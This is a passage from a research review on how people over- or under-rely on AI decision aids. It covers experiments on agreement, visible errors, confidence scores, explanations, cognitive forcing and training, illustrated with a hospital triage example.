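The researchers used the speed-dating task again, with 301 people. The first 20 cases were ones that people in a pilot study had felt confident about. Three versions of the model were each right in 14 of these cases, but one agreed with most people's answer in 40% of them, another in 70% and the third in 100%. Participants didn't learn which answers were right. In the last ten cases, which people found uncertain, all three versions made the same predictions.

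People switched to the model's answers more often if they had seen it agree with them the most than if they had seen it agree the least, a difference of about half a standard deviation. Those who had seen the most agreement also rated the model as more accurate, competent and reliable, although the high- and low-agreement versions were equally accurate. High agreement made people rely more on both wrong and right advice.

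Agreement can still be a useful clue. If a person is right in a share *q* of the cases she feels sure about, the aid is right in a share *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, then:

agreement = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

A nurse who is right in 90% of the cases she feels sure about would agree with the triage aid on 82% of those adults and 58% of those children. She would see the 30-point difference in the aid's reliability as a 24-point difference in agreement. If she were right in only half of the cases she feels sure about, she would agree with the aid equally often for both groups and learn nothing about its reliability.

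So agreement with an aid is a good guide to its reliability for people whose confidence is justified. Lu and Yin deliberately included six cases in which most people were confident and wrong. An aid that corrected those mistakes would have looked worse than one that repeated them. Similarly, an aid that learned triage from nurses' past decisions might agree with them nearly all the time and make the same mistakes, while one that could correct those mistakes would seem unreliable.

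In a second experiment, 466 people learned after the first 20 cases that the model had been right in either 50% or 80% of them. This figure then had a significant effect on their reliance, but how often the model had agreed with them did not. Ignoring agreement protects people from trusting a model that merely shares their mistakes, but Lu and Yin point out that it may also mean discarding useful information. A nurse who hears that the triage aid is right for 75% of patients might pay less attention to how often she disagrees with it about children, which could be her only sign that it is less accurate for them.

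### Visible mistakes

People can also lose trust in an aid because they see it fail. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, asked 361 people in a university laboratory to forecast business students' percentile ranks in their class. Before the main task, some participants made 15 practice forecasts and saw the true results. Some saw a statistical model's forecasts and the results, some saw both sets of forecasts, and some saw nothing.

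Participants then chose whether their bonus would depend on their own forecasts or the model's. The bonus was $1 for each of ten forecasts that fell within 5 percentiles of the truth. The model would have earned them $1.78 on average, and their own forecasts $1.38. But people who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it than people who had not.

The result held when people forecast how US states ranked by number of airline passengers, a task on which they made nearly twice as much error as the model. It also held when people chose between the model and another person. Across the five studies, 741 people saw both records. They were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

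Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The averages from the first study show what changed:

| What people had seen | Confidence in the model | Confidence in themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Neither record | 3.04 | 2.70 |
| Their own record | 3.17 | 2.47 |
| The model's record | 2.49 | 2.60 |
| Both records | 2.63 | 2.66 |

Losing some confidence in the model was reasonable, since it missed by about 23 percentiles on average and came within 5 percentiles less than 20% of the time. People's own forecasts missed by about 27 percentiles, but seeing this did not significantly lower their confidence in themselves. Their trust in the model may therefore have become better calibrated while their choices became worse, because they still trusted their own forecasts too much. Dietvorst and colleagues also found that most people who were equally confident in the model and the human forecasts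 chose the human forecasts.

Visible mistakes are good evidence of an aid's reliability when users compare them with the aid's successes and with their own mistakes. They mislead users when some kinds of mistake are easier to see than others. For example, a nurse may hear about a patient who was sent home and came back seriously ill, but never about one who was admitted unnecessarily.

The paper's title has encouraged a broader conclusion than its results support. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) point out in *Algorithm appreciation* that others have cited the earlier paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it concerns the effect of seeing an algorithm err. According to Yin and colleagues, Logg's own experiments found that people trusted predictions more when they believed the predictions came from an algorithm rather than a human expert. This preference weakened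 when the alternative was their own prediction.

More recent evidence suggests that people trust generative AI less when it makes more mistakes, but that their trust falls too little, which Lee and See call poor resolution. In the 2026 experiment by Anthis and colleagues, average bids to use an AI tool fell from 27 cents after one failure in ten attempts to 21 cents after five. Each success paid 50 cents, so if the tool's success rate stayed the same, each use would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. The value fell by 20 cents, but bids fell by only 6. People should discount a record of only ten attempts somewhat, and caution may have lowered all the bids, but neither easily explains why bids fell so little.

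### Doctors given wrong advice

Experts ought to be better at spotting wrong advice because they can check it against their own knowledge. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues shows how far this helps. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the results for three levels of experience:

| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
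| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The groups were almost equally accurate when the aid's suggestion was right. Experience made a large difference only when the suggestion was wrong, and most of that difference was between moderately and very experienced readers. A hospital that tested its staff only on cases the aid got right would not learn which of them could catch the aid's mistakes.

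The table doesn't show how much harm the wrong suggestions did, because it compares them with right suggestions rather than with no suggestions. Other studies indicate that wrong advice can make clinicians less accurate than they are with no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong AI advice pushed accuracy significantly below the baseline. Right advice increased the probability of an accurate decision tenfold, according to the review, but this must refer to the odds unless fewer than one in ten decisions were right without advice. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians' accuracy fell from its baseline to 61.7% when they used a systematically biased model.

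*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in which 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' answers critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o but didn't have to. Half of the doctors saw the original recommendations, and the other half saw versions with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

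Doctors who saw the original recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those who saw the altered ones scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% interval about 8 to 20). The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with the original recommendations and 76.1% with the altered ones.

These averages cover all six cases, although only three contained errors. If the doctors did equally well on the other three, their first choice was still right in about 62% of the cases with wrong recommendations. So they rejected or ignored much of the bad advice, but far from all. The trial had no group without AI, so part of the gap may come from help the second group did not receive rather than harm from misleading advice.

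Doctors can also fail to benefit from a good model. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave some of 50 doctors access to a language model, while the rest used only conventional resources. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model working alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources.

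Later studies have found more benefit. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' performance on tasks where information arrived in stages. It cites work suggesting larger gains when doctors receive AI training or when the model is part of a collaborative workflow. Its own experiment, which gave doctors suggestions while they were still talking to simulated patients, also found signs of overreliance.

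Doctors who can't tell good AI advice from bad will reject some good advice and follow some bad advice, and changing their overall level of trust will only replace one mistake with the other. Goh's trial therefore doesn't establish that doctors trust AI too little, nor does the Pakistani trial establish that they trust it too much.

### What language models know and what users think they know

Language models usually have some internal indication of when they are wrong. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how much of this information reaches users. They calculated each model's confidence from the probability it gave to its answer. They then showed people the question, the answer and the model's usual explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. In this first experiment, 122 people each judged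 40 answers.

The results use a measure called AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the ratings distinguish right answers from wrong ones no better than chance, and 1 means they do so perfectly.

| Model and questions | Answers right | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of users' confidence |
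|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 55% | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 50% | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 63% | 0.78 | 0.59 |

If the confidence ratings follow normal curves of equal width, the users' figures correspond to a d′ of about 0.3 and the models' to about 1, so people were slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong. An earlier experiment on deceptive reviews, *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* (2020), also found significantly more trust in right predictions than in wrong ones. People therefore do have some ability to tell the two apart, though it seems to be small.

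On the multiple-choice questions, people also gave their own answers. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. Overriding it made the final answers slightly less accurate, because people were right in 33% of those cases and the model's answer would have been right in 39%.

A second experiment, with 179 people, varied the length of the explanations and how certain they sounded. People were more confident in long explanations than in short ones, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for answers of about nine words that gave no reasons. People were less confident when the model wrote that it was not sure, so wording can convey real uncertainty if designers connect it to the model's confidence.

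People in the first experiment also overestimated how often the models answered multiple-choice questions correctly. That finding deserves less weight, because Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the whole range of model confidence and so included unusually many hard ones. Someone who judged a model by everyday use could reasonably have expected higher accuracy. That expectation doesn't explain the poor AUC, which depends on how people ranked the answers, not on their average confidence.

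These models are old, and newer ones make fewer mistakes. But even if users could see all the information a model has about its likely errors, they would still find it hard to tell which answers to trust. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviewed published results on factual questions and found that models' confidence typically separates right answers from wrong with an AUC between 0.70 and 0.85. In one scenario, a model that was wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to cut its error rate to 5%. Users who know the subject can also draw on their own knowledge, but other users have little besides the model's confidence to judge by.

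### Whether knowing about AI helps

Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) tested whether people who know more about AI use its advice better. In the experiment, 9,000 adults in nine countries saw ten pictures of aircraft and had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most cases they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

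People with the least background in AI were slightly averse to its advice, while those with a little background were the most prone to overreliance. The tendency levelled off among people with the most. The measure of background counted knowledge of AI, experience with it and how much people had heard about it. Few people had much knowledge, however, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly.

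Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets knew more about AI and changed their answers roughly 40% less often than the civilians. They switched in 8.5% of cases when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told that it was still being tested. The civilians switched at nearly the same rate in both conditions, 11.7% and 11.4% respectively.

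Kahn and colleagues interpret this as better calibrated trust. The cadets used the information sensibly, but the experiment made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how the adviser was described. The adviser described as well tested was no more accurate, so responding to the description could not improve anyone's decisions.

The cadets were also better at recognising aircraft, getting 77% of the practice pictures right compared with 52% for the civilians, which is close to chance. People who are guessing have more reason to take advice than people who are usually right, so the difference in switching may reflect skill at the task as much as knowledge of AI. AI had also become more familiar between 2022, when the civilians took part, and 2025, when the cadets did.

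The cadets and the civilians reported nearly the same trust in AI, averaging 0.61 and 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1. A tester who relied on the questionnaire would have expected the two groups to behave alike.

### When a person and an AI beat the better of the two

If users could reliably pick out wrong advice, people and AI together should often do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues' *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024) combined the results of many experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. People may still have done better with AI than without it, which is a lower standard.

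Combining people with AI tended to improve performance when people alone were better than the AI, and to reduce it when the AI was better. It also reduced performance on decision-making tasks, but results were better on content-creation tasks.

Simple arithmetic helps explain why a better AI is harder to improve on. With two options, rejecting wrong advice corrects a mistake and rejecting right advice creates one. If the aid is right in a share *p* of cases, users beat the aid alone only if:

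share of wrong advice rejected ÷ share of right advice rejected > p ÷ (1 − p)

| Reliability of the aid | Users must reject wrong advice more than |
|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 times as often as right advice |
| 75% | 3 times as often |
| 90% | 9 times as often |
| 98% | 49 times as often |

Nurses who exactly meet the triage requirement reject 60% of wrong advice and 15% of right advice, so they are four times as likely to reject advice when it is wrong. Their decisions would be more accurate than an aid that is right 75% of the time, but less accurate than one that is right 90% of the time. To improve on an aid that is right 98% of the time while rejecting 60% of its mistakes, they could reject only about 1.2% of its right advice. With more than two options, the ratio between the two rejection rates would have to be even higher.

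The meta-analysis covers studies published between January 2020 and June 2023, and AI has since become much more accurate at many tasks. To keep adding anything, users would also have to get better at recognising wrong advice, and the errors that remain may be the hardest to recognise. A user could still help by having information the aid lacks, such as how ill a child looks, and may then reject very little advice but choose well when to reject it. Henrique and Santos estimate that participants in the experiments they reanalysed would have earned 10% to 38% more points by choosing better whose opinion to follow, though their algorithm also learned about the cases.

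### Low stakes, novices and artificial error rates

Most participants in these experiments had little to lose. Yin and colleagues paid some people 10 cents for each right answer and others only a flat fee, and found no effect on trust. They warn that doctors making life-or-death decisions might behave differently, but it is hard to say how. A nurse who fears sending home a sick child may check the advice more carefully, or may follow it to avoid blame for overruling the system.

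Experts would probably be better than the novices in these experiments at telling good advice from bad. Someone who knows no physics can't recognise a wrong answer to a physics question, however careful they are. When the suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. But expertise can also make people neglect good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on algorithmic forecasts and performed worse. Results from online volunteers are therefore a poor guide to how much nurses would rely on an aid, and only a rough guide to how well they would spot its mistakes.

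The error rates were also far higher than in most useful aids. The advice was wrong in half of the doctors' altered cases and about half of the aircraft cases. Earlier work on highly accurate automation suggests that people may be less watchful when mistakes are rare, so each mistake could do more harm in practice. The total harm could still be much smaller. The doctors' average loss of 14 points over six cases is about 28 points per case with an error, if the other cases were unaffected. With errors in 5% of cases, the same loss per error would lower the average score by only 1.4 points.

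Finally, the experiments needed tasks with answers that could be marked right or wrong. Benk and Sokol argue that researchers often create such tasks by turning open-ended problems into artificial small-world ones, so the results may not carry over to the original decisions.

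## Design changes and training that bring trust into line with reliability

A hospital whose nurses fail the trust test can change what the aid shows, when nurses see its advice or what they learn about it beforehand, but it can't assume that any of these remedies will work. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven found a positive effect on appropriate reliance, five a negative one and six no explicit effect. The negative results are weaker evidence against remedies than they appear, because some concern factors that nobody would choose as a remedy, such as task difficulty or a poor first impression. But three popular remedies were among those with no explicit effect: explanations based on similar examples, explanations based on the features of the case, and displays of the AI's uncertainty. Pham, Illingworth-Vera and Thomas (2026), in *AI interventions as hypothesis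 cues*, add that some remedies seem to worsen overreliance by implying that the AI suits the user's task better than it does.

### Caution and discrimination

Many remedies change how much advice people accept without helping them choose which advice to accept. Suppose nurses accept 120 of 150 correct recommendations and 30 of 50 incorrect ones, so 70% of their decisions are right. A new warning then makes them reject a random tenth of the recommendations they would have accepted. Their overreliance rate improves from 60% to 54%, but the share of their decisions that are right falls to 65.5%.

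*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) compared three ways of making people more careful with AI advice. Four hundred US adults answered two hard law-school admission questions and estimated the number of beans or sweets in two jars, first alone and then after seeing advice from the language model GPT-4o. Good and bad advice were about equally common. One group saw plain advice with reasons. Another saw the same advice with a fixed reminder to verify it. A third saw red highlights on words the model had given a low probability, and a fourth saw the argument but had to work out which answer it supported.

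The table shows what people did on the law-school questions when their first answer differed from the advice. The last two columns, calculated from the published rates, show discrimination (d′) and general leaning (c). A negative c means a leaning towards accepting advice.

| Form of the advice | Right advice taken | Wrong advice taken | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | −0.28 |
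| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| With the answer only implied | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 0.07 |

Highlighting mostly made people more cautious, leading them to take less of the wrong advice but also less of the right advice. Only the reminder reduced overreliance without increasing underreliance. This is surprising, because the same sentence appeared under every answer and didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It could have helped only by prompting people to check.

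The reminder's advantage was barely significant (p = 0.04), came from one of three comparisons, and did not recur with the jars. People may also learn to ignore a warning that never changes. A reminder costs almost nothing, so a hospital could try one, but should test it again after a few weeks.

### Confidence scores

A confidence score is the model's estimate of the chance that its advice is right. It should help users see when the aid is more likely to be right than they are. If the triage aid showed 90% for adults and 60% for children, an average nurse would know to follow it only for adults.

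Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, tested confidence scores with 72 online workers, who predicted from census data whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, then chose between it and the model's. Those who saw scores used the model's prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, while the others used it about equally often at every level of confidence.

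Participants' trust therefore followed the model's confidence, but their final predictions were no more accurate. On their own, participants were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the model, and the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. Even when the model's confidence was lowest, participants' own predictions were no better than the model's. When its confidence was very high, they seldom disagreed with it, so extra trust changed few answers. Similarly, seeing that an aid is right for 60% of children wouldn't help a nurse who is right for only 55%, because she should follow the aid anyway.

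Confidence scores can also be wrong. In *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024), people judged whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Its scores averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

| Average score shown | Recognised that the scores were wrong | Accuracy gained by using the AI |
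|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 29% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (correct) | – | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 26% | 7.2 points |

People who saw inflated scores switched to wrong answers more often, and those who saw low scores more often failed to switch to right ones. People averaged 65% on these photos without help, so anyone who believed a score of 60% had good reason to prefer their own answer.

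Developers can correct an aid's confidence scores by checking them against cases with known answers. If the aid shows 90% for 200 patients but is right for only 150 of them, it should show 75% instead. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021) made a similar correction before their experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* because their model's scores were poorly calibrated. A hospital should check the corrected scores separately for adults and children, because scores that are right on average can still be too high for one group and too low for the other.

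Accurate scores don't always produce the best decisions. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) describes earlier work in which people made more accurate decisions when a model appeared more confident than it should have been. This can happen when people underuse a good model's advice. But inflating the triage aid's scores would encourage nurses to follow its advice about children, where it is less accurate than they are. It would also mislead the nurses, who might stop believing the scores once they found out.

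### Explanations

An explanation should let users check the reasoning behind advice and reject the advice when the reasoning is bad. Bansal and colleagues tested this on three tasks, with about 100 people in each group. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the questions.

On the beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the AI's advice and confidence score, and 88% when highlighted words also explained the advice. On the other tasks, adding explanations to the advice and score didn't significantly improve accuracy either. On the beer reviews and the law-school questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people less accurate when that answer was wrong. An explanation of a wrong answer may convince users who don't know the right one.

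Bansal and colleagues also tried showing arguments for two answers whenever the AI was unsure. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their decisions were no more accurate. Explanations written by a person instead of an algorithm didn't significantly improve the results on the reviews. The experiment provides less evidence about confidence scores, because every group that received advice also saw a score.

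Later experiments have found similar problems. The explanations in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* did not help people correct wrong advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people became more confident after reading explanations but no more accurate. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the AI expressed high certainty, but explanations did not affect their confidence.

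Results with professionals are also mixed:

| Source | Users | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026) | 16 kidney and obstetrics clinicians | With an aid that showed its reasoning, confidence rose but diagnostic accuracy did not rise significantly |
| *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) | Experts in nurse scheduling | They valued the explanations and looked at them, but did not accept significantly more or less advice |
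| Prinster and colleagues (2024), described in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) | Radiologists | Those who saw explanations based on features of the image were more accurate and more receptive to the advice than those who saw explanations based on typical cases |

The radiologists' result shows that the form of an explanation can matter, but not that the radiologists could tell right advice from wrong. Accepting a good aid's advice more often would also make them more accurate. According to *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), almost every type of explanation tested with clinicians has changed how much weight they give to advice, without necessarily improving their ability to recognise wrong advice.

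Explanations are more likely to help when users can check them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people and AI answering questions together, explanations that cited specific evidence from the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. A nurse using the triage aid can check "admit because the oxygen level is 88%" at the bedside, but "admit because of vital signs" is too vague to check. But checking takes time, so this remedy may fail on a busy shift.

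### Deciding before seeing the advice

People who see advice immediately may accept it without thinking about the case. Designers can counter this with cognitive forcing, which means arranging the task so that users have to think for themselves. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three versions in *To Trust or to Think*. Some people had to decide before they saw the advice, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait 30 seconds for it.

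The 199 participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly in 75% of the meals. The table compares the forcing designs with ordinary ones that showed the advice and an explanation at once.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it chose the wrong ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
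| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance but hardly changed overall accuracy. These figures imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient in about 72% of meals if they saw its advice at once, but in only about 67% with forcing. Because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, this small loss cancelled most of the gain from reduced overreliance. With either design, people would have done better if they had always followed the AI.

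Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the results don't show that deciding first works better than a delay. People rated the forcing designs as more complex than the ordinary ones. The forcing designs mostly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, although those people trusted and liked them less than the ordinary designs.

The added time can be large in a hospital. A 30-second wait for each of 400 patients adds up to 3 hours and 20 minutes. Buçinca and colleagues suggest using forcing only where it is likely to improve the decision. With the triage aid, nurses could record their own decision first only when the patient is a child. This would fail if nurses began entering quick guesses just to see the advice. Testers could detect that by checking whether nurses' first decisions became less accurate over time.

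### Expressions of doubt

A language model can express uncertainty in words, and people respond strongly to the wording. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers introduced with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", compared with 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". They relied on 68% of answers introduced with the neutral "I would answer it's", so people relied less on "pretty sure" answers than on those that expressed no level of confidence.

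Phrases that express doubt help people tell right answers from wrong ones better only if the model uses them mainly when it is wrong. Suppose a model gives 150 right answers and 50 wrong ones, and expresses doubt about 45 of the 200. People follow 4% of the doubtful answers and 96% of the others.

| Where the 45 expressions of doubt fall | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
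| On 15 right answers and 30 wrong ones | 87% | 41% |
| At random | 75% | 75% |

The model expresses doubt equally often in both cases, but doubt expressed at random only makes people accept less of its advice, whether right or wrong. A developer who just tells a model to sound humble may get a result close to the second row.

Small differences in how an AI words its uncertainty can also affect reliance. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while an impersonal statement of uncertainty was less effective.

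### Uncertainty about an answer, a step or a word

A language model's uncertainty can vary from one part of an answer to another. In an experiment reported in May 2026, Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether it helps to show users which parts are uncertain. They gave 192 US adults, none of them medical workers, eight hard yes-or-no medical questions with answers from GPT-4o mini, an older language model. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web before deciding.

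A quarter of the participants saw no uncertainty information. The others saw one of three displays:

- a bar with the model's estimate of its uncertainty about the whole answer
- a diagram of the argument, with a score for each step
- red shading on individual words, based on the probability the model gave them

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
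|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| The whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Each step | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Each word | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays made people significantly more accurate or better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Shading individual words made people agree with the model more often overall, perhaps because the unshaded words looked as if someone had checked them. A word's probability is also a poor guide to whether a claim is true, because a model may split probability between two words that mean the same thing. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, similar highlighting made people accept less advice, so a hospital can't predict without a test whether highlighting will make its staff accept more advice or less.

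The step-by-step diagram didn't change agreement, but it reduced checking. With the diagram, people opened links for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and searched the web for 25% instead of 34%. They seem to have treated the scores as a substitute for checking. They were also less confident in their own answers, as were people who saw a score for the whole answer.

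Villavicencio and colleagues conclude that more detail about uncertainty doesn't necessarily make people more careful. The experiment supports this, but it can't show how much of each effect came from the level of detail, because the displays also looked very different. The diagram reorganised the answer into an argument, which may have made it more persuasive. The scores may also have been overconfident, since the researchers deliberately didn't select answers for the quality of their uncertainty estimates. Better scores might improve decisions, especially among users who know enough about the subject to act on them.

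### Telling users about the aid's limits

A hospital could instead explain the aid's weaknesses before anyone uses it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, May 2026) tested this approach with 418 UK adults who broadly represented the population. Participants looked at images of 15 skin lesions with an AI's melanoma score, a score for how familiar the image was to the model, and a map of the areas that influenced the result.

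Before starting, each person received one of five introductions:

| Introduction | Examples | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Low information | None | None |
| Positive | Two predictions in which the AI was confident | None |
| Negative | Two predictions in which the AI was unconfident | None |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident | None |
| Limitations | One confident and one unconfident | Rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly can change the result a lot |

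For each lesion, participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its probable accuracy. They also completed a general trust questionnaire before and after the task. Ventura and colleagues measured how far these ratings were from six indicators of the AI's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases each person saw.

The limitations introduction had some effect on ratings of individual cases. After adjustment for differences such as general willingness to trust AI, the gap between trust ratings and performance differed between the limitations and low-information groups for three of the six indicators, and the gap between accuracy estimates and performance differed for four. The introduction had no reliable effect on scores from the general questionnaire. Whether people saw confident or unconfident examples also made no difference to trust.

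The cases people saw seemed to matter much more than the introduction. Each person saw one of five sets of 15 lesions, and the AI was more accurate on some sets than on others. The set accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well trust ratings matched performance, while the introduction added about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that experience with the aid influenced people more than the introduction did.

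That conclusion is probably too strong. Suppose two people both rate their trust at 70%, but the AI is right in 73% of one person's cases and 53% of the other's. Their ratings are off by 3 and 17 points, even though neither person has noticed anything about the AI. Some of the 31% must arise this way. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the trust ratings themselves.

Calibration also didn't improve over the 15 cases, but participants had little chance to learn because they never found out which predictions were right. They made no decisions based on the advice, so the experiment can't show whether any introduction would have changed their reliance.

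The warning was also hard to act on. A participant who knows that blurring can change a result still can't tell whether the AI is wrong about the image on the screen. A statement such as "This aid is right for 60% of children" would be more useful to a nurse, because she can see which patients are children and compare the figure with her own track record.

### Practice on right and wrong advice

Training can include both cases where the aid succeeds and cases where it fails. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021) proposes an algorithm for selecting these cases. The paper assumes that people decide whether to rely on an aid by comparing a new case with similar ones they remember, and the algorithm chooses examples that should teach them where the aid is strong or weak. Trainees make a prediction for each example and then receive feedback.

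The method in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (2023) adds written descriptions of the kinds of cases where the aid does well or badly. Trainees also receive a card describing the aid's training data, its overall accuracy and the groups of cases on which its accuracy differs. They then practise further on examples they got wrong.

For the triage aid, trainers could use practice cases with the same mix of right and wrong advice as the trust test. That gives every nurse the correct impression of how often the aid fails, which a small random sample may not. Trainers should also choose typical mistakes. If the aid's advice in the practice cases were wrong only for children with a fever, nurses might learn to distrust its advice about fever and still trust it too much for other children.

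A second experiment in *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* shows how training can go wrong. New participants were told whether the AI's confidence scores were too high, too low or correct, then practised on ten photos with feedback. Of those with the overconfident AI, 74% recognised the problem, compared with 26% of the untrained group in the first experiment. Their rate of switching to wrong answers fell from 41% to 32%.

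But trained participants also failed to switch to right answers about 7 percentage points more often. The AI improved their accuracy by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 points without training. Their trust in its predictions fell from 5.2 to 4.4 out of 7, although the predictions were as accurate as before. They had learned that the AI's confidence scores were too high and apparently concluded that its answers were worse too. Training might do better if it taught people how to correct the scores, such as by reading 80% as 70%.

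*Doctors vs. Algorithms* reports that physicians, like other people, struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions. The doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's recommendations contained errors. Knowing about an aid's weaknesses isn't enough, so hospitals should judge training by how staff respond to wrong advice afterwards.

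### Users who reject too much

Most remedies aim to reduce overreliance, but some professionals rely too little on AI. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists rarely changed their minds. They switched in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first decision was wrong and the AI's advice was right, and kept their decision in 487 of the 569 cases (86%) where they were right and the advice was wrong.

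The second figure means that they abandoned a right decision in 14% of the cases with wrong advice. They were therefore no more likely to give up a wrong decision than a right one, so the figure is not evidence of good judgement. In total, they corrected 139 mistakes and made 82 new ones, a net gain of 57 right decisions.

If the dermatologists had taken half of the advice in these cases at random, they would have corrected about 692 mistakes and made about 285 new ones, a net gain of about 407. Greater trust would have helped even if they had become no better at recognising wrong advice, but only because the AI was right far more often than the dermatologists when one was right and the other wrong. If the AI had usually been wrong in such cases, the same increase in trust would have done harm.

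A hospital can encourage people to use a good aid by showing them the aid's record beside their own for the same kind of patient. If the advice is a number, the hospital can also let them adjust it slightly, as in the forecasting experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues. But people may still prefer their own judgement after seeing the aid do better, and a sense of control may lead them to accept more wrong advice as well as more right advice.

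### Choosing a remedy from the test result

The hospital should first check for simple causes, such as a form that nurses have to fill in whenever they reject advice. If the problem remains, the pattern of results can help the hospital decide what to try.

| Test result | Remedy to try | Measure that would show success |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform overreliance: users accept too much advice of every kind | Have users decide before they see the advice, starting with the cases where mistakes do most harm | Overreliance falls and the total cost of wrong decisions falls with it |
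| Uniform underreliance: users reject too much advice of every kind | Show the aid's record beside the users' own for the same kind of case | Underreliance falls and users make fewer wrong decisions |
| Failure in one condition, such as children | Show the aid's reliability for that condition beside the advice, or stop giving advice there | Users make fewer wrong decisions in that condition and no more elsewhere |
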